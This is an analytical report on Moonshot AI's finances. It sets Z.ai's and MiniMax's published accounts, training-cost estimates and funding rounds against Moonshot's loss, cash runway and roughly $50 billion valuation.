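The accusations concern distillation, which means training a model on answers from a more capable one. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and four other Chinese developers of doing this illicitly. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Moonshot denies that copying explains K3's performance, and no court or agency seems to have ruled on the accusations.

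The dispute could hurt sales in two ways. Companies may avoid a supplier that their own government accuses of theft, especially if they also buy from Anthropic. And if Moonshot did rely on distillation, it will find it harder to keep up now that American labs have better defences. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), those defences are partly why Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters.

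Since 19 November, an American rule has required licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Those data centres had given Chinese companies a way to use Nvidia's chips without importing them. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A lab with nothing new to sell for a year would probably have to cut its prices several times as other models overtook its own.

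The rule also affects Moonshot's Chinese competitors. It could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later, which would give K3.1 Pro more time near the top of the open-weight models. The rule doesn't delay American labs, so Kimi could stay ahead of its Chinese rivals and still lose customers to Sonnet and GPT at the same price.

Z.ai may also need fewer chips to compete. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as K3.1 Pro. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If customers find the same in their own work, Z.ai could afford to charge less than Moonshot for similar performance, because its model takes much less memory to run. GLM-5.4 processed 1.4 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 7 December, more than a quarter of K3.1 Pro's total.

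## What the accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax show about losses

Moonshot has never published accounts, but two of its closest Chinese rivals, Z.ai and MiniMax, have to because they are listed in Hong Kong. Z.ai listed on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax a day later. Like Moonshot, both publish model weights, buy much of their computing power from other companies and sell to customers around the world. Their 2025 accounts are audited, but their figures for the first half of 2026 are not.

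### Which losses the press reported

The Next Web reported that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, lost almost $500 million in 2025 on revenue of about $107 million, and that MiniMax lost $250 million on $79 million. Both losses are adjusted, meaning they leave out some expenses that the companies consider misleading. Both companies' statutory losses, which follow accounting rules and include all expenses, were much larger.

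MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a statutory loss of $1.87 billion, nearly 24 times the company's revenue. Z.ai's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its registered name at the time, Knowledge Atlas Technology, gives a statutory loss of 4.72 billion yuan and an adjusted loss of 3.18 billion yuan. At July's exchange rate of 6.78 yuan to the dollar, these are $696 million and $469 million, so "almost $500 million" matches only the adjusted loss.

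The table shows how each company got from one figure to the other.

| 2025 | Z.ai, million yuan | MiniMax, million dollars |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Statutory loss** | **4,718** | **1,871.6** |
| Changes in what the company owes investors on their shares | −937 | −1,589.9 |
| Share-based pay | −558 | −24.0 |
| Cost of listing | −41 | −6.9 |
| **Adjusted loss** | **3,182** | **250.9** |

### How a rising valuation produces a loss

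Investors in a private company usually receive preferred shares, which convert into ordinary shares when the company lists. Until then, the investors may have a right to their money back, for example if the company fails to list by an agreed date. Because the company might have to pay, accounting rules can treat the shares as a debt. MiniMax valued that debt at the shares' current value and recorded each increase as a loss.

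Suppose investors pay $100 million for preferred shares representing 10 percent of a company, valuing the company at $1 billion, and the company records those shares as debt. A year later, new investors value the company at $3 billion. The original shares are now worth $300 million, so the company's debt has grown by $200 million and it reports a $200 million loss, although it has paid out no cash. When the company lists, the preferred shares convert into ordinary shares and the $300 million debt disappears.

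This accounted for 85 percent of MiniMax's statutory loss in 2025. New funding helped the company's cash and investments grow from $881 million to $1.05 billion that year. When the company listed in January, $3.6 billion of preferred shares that had counted as debt became ordinary equity.

Z.ai, by contrast, did not restate its investors' shares at market value. It attributed the larger charge in 2025 to new funding that came with a right to repayment. The charge made up only a fifth of its statutory loss.

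If Moonshot accounts for its investors' shares as MiniMax did, its prospectus could show a very large statutory loss for 2026 simply because its valuation has risen from $4.3 billion to about $50 billion.

The adjusted loss is a better guide to how much cash a company uses, but it makes the business look better than it is because it excludes share-based pay. Employees accept shares in place of some of their salary, and issuing those shares reduces existing owners' stakes in the company. Including share-based pay, the 2025 losses were about $552 million at Z.ai and $275 million at MiniMax.

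### Results since 2024

The first table is in millions of yuan. Its 2026 figures come from Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| Z.ai | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 312 | 724 | 191 | 954 |
| Gross margin | 56.3% | 41.0% | 50.0% | 26.4% |
| Research spending | 2,195 | 3,180 | 1,595 | 2,131 |
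| Statutory loss | 2,958 | 4,718 | 2,358 | 2,072 |
| Adjusted loss | 2,466 | 3,182 | 1,752 | 1,964 |
| Adjusted loss per yuan of revenue | 7.9 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 2.1 |

The second is in millions of dollars, and its 2026 figures come from MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| MiniMax | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
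| Revenue | 30.5 | 79.0 | 30.4 | 116.6 |
| Gross margin | 12.2% | 25.4% | 12.1% | 17.9% |
| Research spending | 189.0 | 252.8 | 124.3 | 296.9 |
| Statutory loss | 465.2 | 1,871.6 | 402.2 | 358.0 |
| Adjusted loss | 244.2 | 250.9 | 138.7 | 293.0 |
| Adjusted loss per dollar of revenue | 8.0 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

Z.ai and MiniMax each took in more revenue in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Both lose far less relative to revenue than they did in 2024, but their losses are still growing. Compared with the first half of 2025, the adjusted loss rose 12 percent at Z.ai and more than doubled at MiniMax.

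Z.ai's statutory loss fell by 12 percent because its listing cut the charge for its investors' shares from 429 million yuan to 22 million. Without that charge in either period, the loss would have risen by about 120 million yuan. MiniMax's statutory loss fell by 11 percent for the same reason. Headlines such as Stockopedia's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* are right about the statutory loss, but can easily give the impression that losses also fell without the charge.

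MiniMax's progress also looks weaker against the second half of 2025 (the full-year figures minus those for the first half). Its adjusted loss per dollar of revenue rose from $2.31 in that period to $2.51 in the first half of 2026. Research spending more than doubled between the two half-years, about as fast as revenue, but gross margin fell from 34 percent to 18 percent. The company describes 18 percent as an improvement because it compares the figure with the 12 percent of a year earlier.

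Z.ai lost 2.7 yuan per yuan of revenue in one half-year and 2.1 in the next. Part of this improvement was unrelated to selling models. Z.ai's share of the profits of companies it partly owns was 144 million yuan, and it gained 50 million on investments. Without those two items, it would have lost about 2.3 yuan per yuan of revenue.

### Thin margins on API sales

Z.ai's gross margin fell by more than half in two years because the company changed what it sells. In 2024 it mostly installed models on customers' own computers, at a gross margin of 66 percent. By the first half of 2026 it mostly sold API access to models that it ran itself, at a margin of 24.6 percent. The API business's margin had risen from 3.3 percent in 2024 but was still much lower than the older business's.

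Something similar probably happened at MiniMax. Its API and other business services grew from about a third of revenue in the second half of 2025 to 63 percent in the first half of 2026, while its gross margin almost halved. MiniMax does not publish a separate margin for each business, so the link between the two changes is unproven.

Z.ai's other claims suggest that its margin should be rising quickly. The company says its average API price rose by about 101 percent between the start of 2026 and late August, and that the cost of producing a token fell by 80 percent. Applied to the 22 percent API margin of late 2025, those changes would give a margin above 90 percent. The reported 24.6 percent covers only January to June, and Z.ai first moved a heavily used model entirely onto a large cluster of Chinese chips in August, so some of the savings may have come after the reported period.

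Z.ai probably received less revenue per token in August than in January, despite its higher list prices. Cheng reported in *China’s Z.ai reaches USD 1 billion in ARR after 15-fold growth* that annualized revenue grew 15-fold between January and July. By August it was about 24 times January's level, but the number of tokens Z.ai processed had grown more than 40-fold since the beginning of the year. Z.ai's new GLM-5.3-Flash costs a tenth as much as GLM-5.2, and subscribers to its coding plan pay a flat fee.

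### What August's revenue would do to the losses

According to Cheng, Z.ai's annualized revenue (ARR) grew from $100 million to $1 billion in five months, which took Anthropic 15 months. It then reached $1.6 billion in August, when MiniMax's was above $800 million. 晚点LatePost took the August figures from the companies' results and investor calls, and noted that neither company had clearly explained what it meant by ARR. If Z.ai's figure is its August revenue multiplied by 12, it took in about $133 million that month, nearly as much as the $142 million it booked in the previous half-year.

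The next table combines August's revenue with each company's gross margin and average monthly spending from the first half, in millions of dollars. It uses Z.ai's API margin because nearly all of the company's growth comes from its API.

| One month | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 133 | 67 |
| Gross profit | 33 | 12 |
| Research | −53 | −49 |
| Marketing and administration | −7 | −10 |
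| **Result** | **−27** | **−47** |

Z.ai would lose about 20 cents per dollar of revenue, far less than in the first half, and would break even with a gross margin of 45 percent. MiniMax would still lose about 70 cents per dollar and would need a gross margin of 88 percent to break even, which no company that serves large models is likely to reach. MiniMax therefore has to sell much more or spend less on research.

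Both results are probably too optimistic because they assume research spending has stayed the same since June. MiniMax's research spending more than doubled in a year. According to Stockopedia, analysts expect Z.ai to take in 5 billion yuan in 2026 and to make an adjusted profit by 2028. That revenue forecast implies average sales of about $100 million a month in the second half, below August's level, so it looks low unless growth has reversed.

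### What the two companies sold in 2025

In 2025, neither Z.ai nor MiniMax depended much on sales that third-party hosts could take from them. Free weights, which The Next Web blames for the losses, therefore explain little of the two companies' 2025 results.

| Share of revenue | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Z.ai: installing models for customers | 84.5% | 73.7% | 13.5% |
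| Z.ai: open platform and API | 15.5% | 26.3% | 86.5% |
| MiniMax: its own apps | 71.4% | 67.2% | 36.6% |
| MiniMax: open platform and business services | 28.6% | 32.8% | 63.4% |

Z.ai concentrated on companies and governments, as 李's article on Kimi's commercial prospects explains, and worked on projects such as a national AI platform for Malaysia. These customers pay for someone to connect a model to their systems, adapt it and keep it running, which is work that hosts selling tokens over the internet don't compete for.

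MiniMax earned most of its revenue from consumer apps. The best known are Talkie, in which people chat with invented characters, and Hailuo AI, which generates videos. Someone who has spent months talking to a character on Talkie gains nothing when an American hosting company also offers a MiniMax model.

Free weights could still hurt Z.ai's installation business, since a customer with good engineers can download a model and install it without help. Z.ai's revenue from installing general-purpose models fell 55 percent in the first half of 2026. The company attributes the fall to choosing its projects more carefully and to some customers moving to its API. Customers installing free models themselves may be another reason, but Z.ai was already publishing leading open-weight models in 2025, when its installation revenue doubled.

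The timing also counts against The Next Web's explanation. In 2024, when API and similar services brought in less than a third of revenue at either company, Z.ai lost 7.9 yuan per yuan of revenue and MiniMax lost $8 per dollar. By the first half of 2026, those services brought in most of the revenue at both companies, so hosts could take far more business from them. Yet losses had fallen to 2.1 yuan per yuan of revenue at Z.ai and $2.50 per dollar at MiniMax. Rapid growth could have hidden some damage from hosts, but there is no sign that hosts caused the original losses.

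### How much of the loss free weights could explain

Accounts record what a company sold, so they cannot show the sales it lost to other companies that host its models. Z.ai relies on this omission when it argues that wide distribution brings feedback from real tasks, so open source is not a cost item. Lost sales are still a cost, and their possible size can be estimated by asking what the companies might have earned with private weights.

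PitchBook (2026), a firm that collects data on private companies, estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If free weights are the only reason that Z.ai and MiniMax earn less than that on API sales, then with private weights they could raise prices, without losing customers, until their API margins reached 44 percent. Z.ai would have to raise prices by about 35 percent and MiniMax by about 47 percent, assuming MiniMax's API margin is the same as its overall margin.

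Suppose also that hosts sold as much use of each company's models as the company itself did, and that all the hosts' customers would otherwise have bought from the company at the higher price. The table shows the result for the first half of 2026.

| | Z.ai, million yuan | MiniMax, million dollars |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adjusted loss | 1,964 | 293.0 |
| Gain from higher prices | −286 | −34.5 |
| Gain from the hosts' customers | −489 | −47.7 |
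| **Remaining loss** | **1,189** | **210.8** |

Even on these assumptions, about 60 percent of Z.ai's loss and 72 percent of MiniMax's would remain. The assumptions are generous, because some customers would have refused to pay more and others would never have heard of either company without its open weights.

The weak point is that nobody publishes the hosts' sales. To eliminate the loss, hosts would have had to sell about 3.4 times as much as Z.ai did, or 5.4 times as much as MiniMax did, which isn't impossible for a popular open-weight model. For 2025, the same calculation gives about 26 times for Z.ai and 16 times for MiniMax, which is far less believable. The claim that free weights cause the losses therefore fails for 2025, the year the press figures cover, but it deserves more attention now that both companies depend on their APIs.

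### What research and computing explain

Research spending explains much more of the losses. In 2025 it was 3.18 billion yuan at Z.ai and $253 million at MiniMax, within 1 percent of each company's adjusted loss. Gross profit and investment income roughly covered marketing and administration, so without research spending both companies would have come close to breaking even. The match isn't exact, because research spending includes some share-based pay that the adjusted loss leaves out.

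Z.ai and MiniMax spend most of their research budgets on computing. Z.ai paid its 981 employees a total of 482 million yuan, including shares, in the first half of 2026. Even if all of them had worked in research, 77 percent of the research budget would have gone on something other than pay. The same calculation for MiniMax's 568 employees also gives 77 percent. MiniMax attributes the growth in its research spending mainly to cloud services for training, and Z.ai attributes the growth in its own to investment in training models.

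Serving customers, by contrast, did not add to either company's loss in these periods, because both had a positive gross margin. That margin depends partly on how a company divides its computing costs between research and serving customers. If the same chips train models at night and serve customers by day, counting more of their cost as research raises the gross margin but leaves the total loss unchanged, so the total loss is a more reliable figure than the split between research and serving costs.

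Giving weights away probably does raise research spending somewhat, because other hosts soon sell the same model and the lab has to release a better one before prices fall. But a lab with private weights also loses customers when a competitor releases a better model, and Z.ai and MiniMax would still have to keep up with DeepSeek, Moonshot and the American labs if they stopped publishing their weights.

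### Losses at a lab with private weights

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and, like Moonshot, earns most of its revenue from customers who pay by the token, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus shows what a much larger lab earns when no host can copy its product.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, its revenue rose to $17 billion but it made an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity bought under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long-term deals. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo,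 2026) puts the cost of this short-term capacity at $5 billion.

The loss also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was 15 percent of revenue, down from 19 percent in the second quarter.

Anthropic's statutory result looks far worse, for much the same reason as MiniMax's. Anthropic had raised money with convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares, and the notes rose in value as the company did. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, including an accounting charge of $94 billion related to financing agreements. That net loss was more than $3 for every dollar of revenue over the nine months, while the operating loss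 in the third quarter was about 3 cents per dollar.

Anthropic keeps its weights private but still faced expensive computing and competition on price. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. But relative to revenue, Anthropic's operating loss is much smaller than Z.ai's, which is 2.1 yuan per yuan of revenue, and private weights may account for part of the difference.

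Size probably accounts for more. Z.ai spent about $317 million on research in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic took in that much every two days in the third quarter. Training costs the same however few customers a lab has, so a small lab's research budget can easily exceed its revenue. Anthropic also has better access to advanced chips, and Cheng notes that businesses in North America are more willing to pay for software. A small American lab with private weights would be a fairer comparison because it would share these advantages but not Anthropic's size.

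Z.ai's results for the first half of 2026 are more useful for judging Moonshot than the $500 million and $250 million figures reported in the press. By then Z.ai, like Moonshot, sold mainly through its API. But it employs three times as many people as Moonshot, charges much less per token and runs smaller models, increasingly on Chinese chips.

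## Estimating Moonshot's own losses and how long its cash lasts

Moonshot has not published a profit or loss for any year, and no copy of its confidential listing application seems to have leaked.

虎嗅 reported in July 2026 that Moonshot was still making a loss. In September, the financial writer Warren Yang wrote in *Moonshot aims for meteoric valuation with a $3 billion Hong Kong IPO* that the company was losing money because of the cost of computing and its low prices. Neither gave a figure, so the size of the loss has to be estimated from what is known about Moonshot's staff, models and chips.

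### Staff and advertising

Yang Zhilin keeps the team small, at about 300 people with an average age under 30. According to 钛媒体, he wants a high ratio of chips to people and thinks a much larger team would be less inventive.

Z.ai pays its employees an average of about $145,000 a year, including shares. At that rate, Moonshot's staff would cost about $43 million a year. If Moonshot paid three times as much to keep its researchers, the total would be about $130 million.

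The advertising that Moonshot cut in early 2025 had cost more than that first figure, about $100 million a year. Moonshot may have resumed some of it since, but most of its new revenue comes from developers, who tend to choose a model by testing it.

### What the training run for K3 probably cost

Moonshot does not seem to have published a training cost for K3. The best-known figure for any of its models is $4.6 million for K2 Thinking, but CEO Yang Zhilin told Reddit users that this number was not official and that the cost was hard to quantify because a major part of it was research and experiments (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

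A price of $4.6 million is believable for a single training run. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens of training text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, three times as many as inference, because it also calculates how to adjust each weight. K2 therefore needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

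Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published by the research group Epoch AI, convert operations into dollars with a simple formula:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's top speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

Moonshot trained K2 on Nvidia's H800 chips, according to Deep News' *Yang Zhilin Responds* (2025). An H800 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. Denain and Wu assume that training achieves 15 to 35 percent of this and that a chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25 percent and $2, training K2 would have taken 3.3 million chip-hours and cost $6.7 million. Across both ranges, the cost would have been between $3.6 million and $17 million.

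K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so training it takes more than three times as much compute per token as training K2 did. The amount of text Moonshot used is unknown, so the table covers three possible amounts, starting with K2's.

| Training text, trillion tokens | Chip-hours, millions | Cost at 25% and $2 an hour | Full range |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15.5 | 10.9 | $22 million | $12–54 million |
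| 30 | 21.1 | $42 million | $23–105 million |
| 50 | 35.1 | $70 million | $38–176 million |

Training K3 on 30 trillion tokens would have taken 44 days on 20,000 H800s. Moonshot may have used other chips, which would change both the time and the cost.

These amounts leave out most of the post-training, in which Moonshot trained nine separate "teacher" models, covering general, agentic and coding work at three levels of reasoning effort, and then combined their abilities in one model. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company also created 51.2 million sandboxes, small isolated computers in which a model can practise tasks, during training and evaluation. In this kind of training, chips spend much of their time generating answers, so Denain and Wu assume that the chips run at only 5 to 20 percent of their top speed. At that speed, each operation costs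 more than in the main run.

### From one run to a research budget

A lab runs many smaller experiments before the final training run, and it may also train whole models that it never releases. To estimate this other work's share of the cost, Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research computing over a year with the cost of the final runs for the models released soon afterwards.

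| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

If K3's final run cost $42 million and made up the same share of Moonshot's research computing spending as final runs did at these companies, that spending would total between $186 million and $440 million. This excludes salaries and the final runs for the other models Moonshot released in 2026.

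Moonshot's share could lie outside this range. Denain and Wu stress that their estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error. They suggest that a lab behind the frontier can skip some experiments by learning from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not. K3's design was unusual enough that Moonshot probably had to run many of the experiments itself.

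### Three estimates for 2026

All three estimates use 2026 revenue of $640 million, the middle of the earlier range of $560 million to $720 million. They also include $100 million for marketing and administration, roughly what Z.ai and MiniMax spend in a year. They differ only in gross margin and research spending.

Comparable gross margins range from 18 percent for MiniMax to 44 percent for Anthropic, by PitchBook's estimate, with Z.ai's API at 25 percent. The estimates for Moonshot use margins of 45, 30 and 15 percent. The lowest allows for Moonshot's very large model and generous subscriptions.

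Research spending is harder to estimate. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai spent $2.20 on research per dollar of revenue and MiniMax spent $2.50. At August's revenue, and assuming unchanged research budgets, those figures fall to about 40 cents and 73 cents. Applying this range of ratios to Moonshot's revenue gives research spending of $260 million to $1.6 billion. The middle estimate uses $600 million, about what each rival would spend in a year at its first-half pace. The other two use $300 million and $1.2 billion.

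| 2026, million dollars | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| Gross margin | 45% | 30% | 15% |
| Gross profit | 288 | 192 | 96 |
| Research, including researchers' pay | −300 | −600 | −1,200 |
| Marketing and administration | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| **Loss** | **−112** | **−508** | **−1,204** |

These are closer to adjusted losses than to statutory ones, because they exclude any charge for the rising value of investors' shares.

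Research spending affects the estimated loss most. Raising it from $300 million to $1.2 billion adds $900 million to the loss, while cutting the gross margin from 45 to 15 percent adds only $192 million. Using $560 million or $720 million for revenue changes the middle estimate by $24 million either way. The margin will matter more as Moonshot grows. On revenue of $2 billion, the same 30-point cut would add $600 million to the loss.

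The number of chips offers a rough check. The middle estimate, minus $45 million for researchers' pay, leaves about $1 billion for inference and research computing together, enough to rent 57,000 chips all year at $2 an hour each. The low estimate would cover 35,000 chips and the high one 97,000. Moonshot reportedly gets about 20,000 from Alibaba, and these make up a considerable part of its capacity. Unless it has far more chips elsewhere or pays much higher rents, the high estimate is too high. A loss of $100 million to $500 million seems most likely for 2026, or 16 to 78 cents per dollar of revenue.

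### How long the cash lasts

At the end of 2025 Moonshot had more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion), according to an internal letter by Yang Zhilin quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China's Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round*. The total includes the $500 million from that round.

By Cheng's count, Moonshot then raised about $3 billion between January and May 2026, including the $2 billion round that Sacra lists for May. It raised another $3.5 billion in July, bringing the total, with the opening balance, to $7.9 billion. 金融界's *月之暗面冲刺港股，智谱、MiniMax深度回调，大模型的“稀缺性溢价”还能撑多久？* (2026) relayed a report that Moonshot had completed one more private round by early October, but the total excludes it because the amount raised is unclear.

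The next table shows how many months Moonshot's cash would last from January 2027, after subtracting each estimated loss for 2026. In the second row, the annual loss stays the same. In the third, revenue reaches $2 billion in 2027 and stays there, while research spending doubles every year.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cash at the end of 2026 | $7.8 billion | $7.4 billion | $6.7 billion |
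| Months if the loss stays the same | 834 | 175 | 67 |
| Months if research doubles each year | 51 | 37 | 24 |

The second row assumes steady research spending, which no leading lab has maintained for long, so it is more a calculation than a forecast. The third is deliberately harsh because it assumes no revenue growth after 2027. Even in the worst case, Moonshot would have enough cash for two years.

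A company's loss can differ from the cash it uses. Customers' prepayments bring in cash early, while deposits on computing contracts and any chip purchases use cash long before their full cost appears in the accounts. Some of the money raised may also have gone to existing shareholders. Moonshot had to replace its offshore holding structure with a Chinese one before filing for its listing, and outsiders don't know what that cost.

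### Why Moonshot keeps raising money

At the end of 2025, Yang Zhilin wrote that Moonshot was in no rush to list. Nine months later, it had reportedly applied to list, with much more cash than before. Z.ai's experience helps explain the change.

Z.ai raised HK$4.35 billion ($559 million) when it listed in January. Cheng reports that by the end of June it had used more than 93 percent of the net proceeds, much of it on research and computing infrastructure. It therefore spent roughly $500 million in under six months, while its adjusted loss for the half-year was about $290 million. Infrastructure spending probably explains part of the gap, because a company pays for equipment when it buys it but records the expense over several years. Z.ai may also have chosen to spend the listing money first and keep its other cash, so it wasn't necessarily about to run out.

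In July Z.ai sold new shares worth about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion), according to Cheng; Warren Yang puts the amount at HK$33.6 billion. Both figures are more than seven times what its listing raised. Z.ai expects to use the money before 2027, or almost $670 million a month. If Moonshot spent at that rate from January, the $7.4 billion in the middle case would last 11 months instead of 175.

MiniMax also returned to investors quickly. In its prospectus, *Global Offering*, it set aside only about a tenth of the listing proceeds for working capital and general purposes. The company raised HK$4.8 billion in January and, by Warren Yang's count, another HK$16 billion once its existing shareholders were free to sell in July. Cheng describes a sale of 35.6 million new shares and HK$6.5 billion in convertible bonds. Both companies raised more later in the year than they did by listing.

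Moonshot has similar reasons to raise money before it needs it. A large computing contract can run for years, and the supplier will want evidence that the customer can pay for all of it. 钛媒体 cites Anthropic's agreement with the cloud company Lambda, worth about $35 billion, and a planned one with Nscale worth about $45 billion. Moonshot's contracts are surely much smaller, but a single commitment for the chips behind its next model could use up a cash balance that seems large enough to cover years of losses.

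Cheng argues that listing while K3 was competitive would let Moonshot turn a temporary technical lead into a lasting financial one. If Moonshot waited until it was short of cash, it might have to sell shares just after a rival had overtaken its model. Investors would then pay less per share, and existing shareholders would give up more of the company to raise the same sum.

By 钛媒体's demanding test, this dependence will end only when one generation of models earns enough to pay for most of the next. In the middle estimate, gross profit covers about a third of the $600 million in research spending in 2026. At the same margin, revenue of $2 billion would produce enough gross profit to cover all $600 million, but only half of the research budget if it had doubled by then.

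The planned listing, which could raise up to $5 billion in the first quarter of 2027 according to 金融界, would not make Moonshot's cash last much longer. If research spending doubled every year, the full $5 billion would last less than seven months in the middle case, because Moonshot would be losing about $9 billion a year by then.

### The budgets Moonshot is up against

OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025, according to Stanford University figures that Cheng cites, and planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Moonshot's $7.9 billion would pay for 58 days at the 2026 rate. Anthropic expected to spend about $19 billion in 2026, so the same money would last it five months. That forecast was probably too low, since Anthropic's short-term computing contracts alone cost $5 billion in the third quarter.

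Much of this computing serves customers, and both American labs have far more customers than Moonshot, so research budgets are a fairer comparison. Even so, OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, more than eight times the middle estimate of Moonshot's entire research budget for 2026, and OpenAI's spending has risen steeply since.

Moonshot has made up some of the difference through efficiency. Genaiassembling reports that, by Moonshot's own measurements, K3's design and training methods get about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of computing as K2's did. At that rate, $600 million would go as far as $1.5 billion did with the older methods. Moonshot published many of the new methods along with the weights, so competitors with larger budgets can use them too.

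## Setting the valuation against the revenue

Investors usually judge a company's price by comparing it with the company's profit. Moonshot makes a loss, so they use a revenue multiple, which is its valuation divided by its annualized revenue. In October 2026 the valuation was about $50 billion, and the latest known annualized revenue, an unaudited figure from August, was $1 billion, which gives a multiple of about 50. Whether that is reasonable depends mostly on how fast Moonshot can grow and how much of each sale it keeps.

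### From $4.3 billion to $50 billion

In July, Moonshot and its new investors agreed that the company was worth $31.5 billion before their investment (the pre-money valuation). The investors then put in a little over $3.5 billion, which brought the valuation to about $35 billion including the new money (the post-money valuation) and gave them about a tenth of the company.

Press reports gave several valuations for this round. Bloomberg Law's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) gave $30 billion in early June, when the talks had just begun. Later reports gave either $31.5 billion, which excludes the new money, or $35 billion, which includes it, so the difference between those two figures doesn't show a rise in value.

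The table combines figures, in billions of dollars, from 金融界, 凤凰网 and CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot to raise $2 billion at $20 billion valuation*. The pre-money figures for December and May are the post-money valuations minus the amounts raised.

| Round | Raised | Pre-money | Post-money |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| December 2025 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| January and February 2026, three rounds | 1.9 | unclear | 10 to 18 |
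| May 2026 | about 2 | 18 | 20 |
| July 2026 | 3.5 | 31.5 | 35 |
| Completed by early October 2026 | unknown | about 50 | above 50 |

The figures for the winter rounds are the least certain. 凤凰网 reports that the valuation rose from $10 billion to $18 billion but doesn't make clear whether this includes the new money, and 金融界 lists only one round, of just over $700 million. CnTechPost's total for January to May is $3.9 billion, about $900 million more than Cheng's, so Moonshot may have somewhat more cash than the earlier estimate implied.

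In July, TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly plans final pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) described the $50 billion as a pre-money target. In *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, Kitson (2026) reported a valuation of around $50 billion once the round was complete, but did not say whether that included the new investment. The difference is probably small. If Moonshot raised $3 billion at a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, its post-money valuation would be $53 billion, 6 percent higher.

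Moonshot was valued at $2.5 billion after Alibaba led a round in February 2024. Its valuation took almost two years to reach $4.3 billion, then rose to nearly 12 times that in the next ten months.

### Why the multiple fell while the price rose

Investors paid more for Moonshot in each round, but they paid less for each dollar of its revenue.

| | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
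| May round | $20 billion | $200 million (April) | 100 |
| June talks | $30 billion | $300 million (June) | 100 |
| July round | $35 billion | $300 million (June) | 117 |
| October round | $50 billion | $1 billion (August) | 50 |
| October round, if Moonshot meets its target | $50 billion | $2 billion (December) | 25 |

China Money Network's *China’s Moonshot AI Prepares for $30 Billion IPO in Hong Kong* (2026) noted in July that the valuation was 100 times revenue. From the June talks to the October round, the valuation rose by two-thirds while revenue more than tripled, so the multiple halved.

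The valuation did not have to rise as fast as revenue because it already included some of the growth. Investors who pay 100 times revenue for a company expect it to grow. When some of the expected sales arrive, revenue rises, but the company is worth more only if those sales were larger or came sooner than investors had expected.

Part of the fall also comes from the dates of the revenue figures. The July round closed 13 days after K3 came out, when its investors may well have known that sales had jumped. The price they paid was 35 times sales if measured against August's revenue. If revenue was then rising steadily towards the December target, it would have been about $1.3 billion a year by early October, making $50 billion about 39 times sales. On those figures, investors valued Moonshot's revenue about as highly in October as in July.

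The multiple is higher on recognized revenue, which a prospectus would have to report. A $50 billion valuation is 78 times recognized revenue of $640 million, the middle of the range estimated for 2026.

### What sales would justify $50 billion

Working backwards from the price gives the sales that Moonshot would need. Suppose investors want 20 percent a year for taking the risk of owning a young company, and plan to hold their shares for five years. Moonshot would then have to be worth

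$50 billion × 1.2⁵ = $124 billion

in 2031. If investors then pay ten times revenue, Moonshot needs sales of $12.4 billion. Starting from $1 billion, sales would have to grow by

(12.4 ÷ 1)^(1/5) − 1 = 66 percent

every year. Anthropic took in almost as much, $11.6 billion, in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

The table shows the sales needed in 2031, and in brackets the yearly growth from $1 billion, for other returns and multiples.

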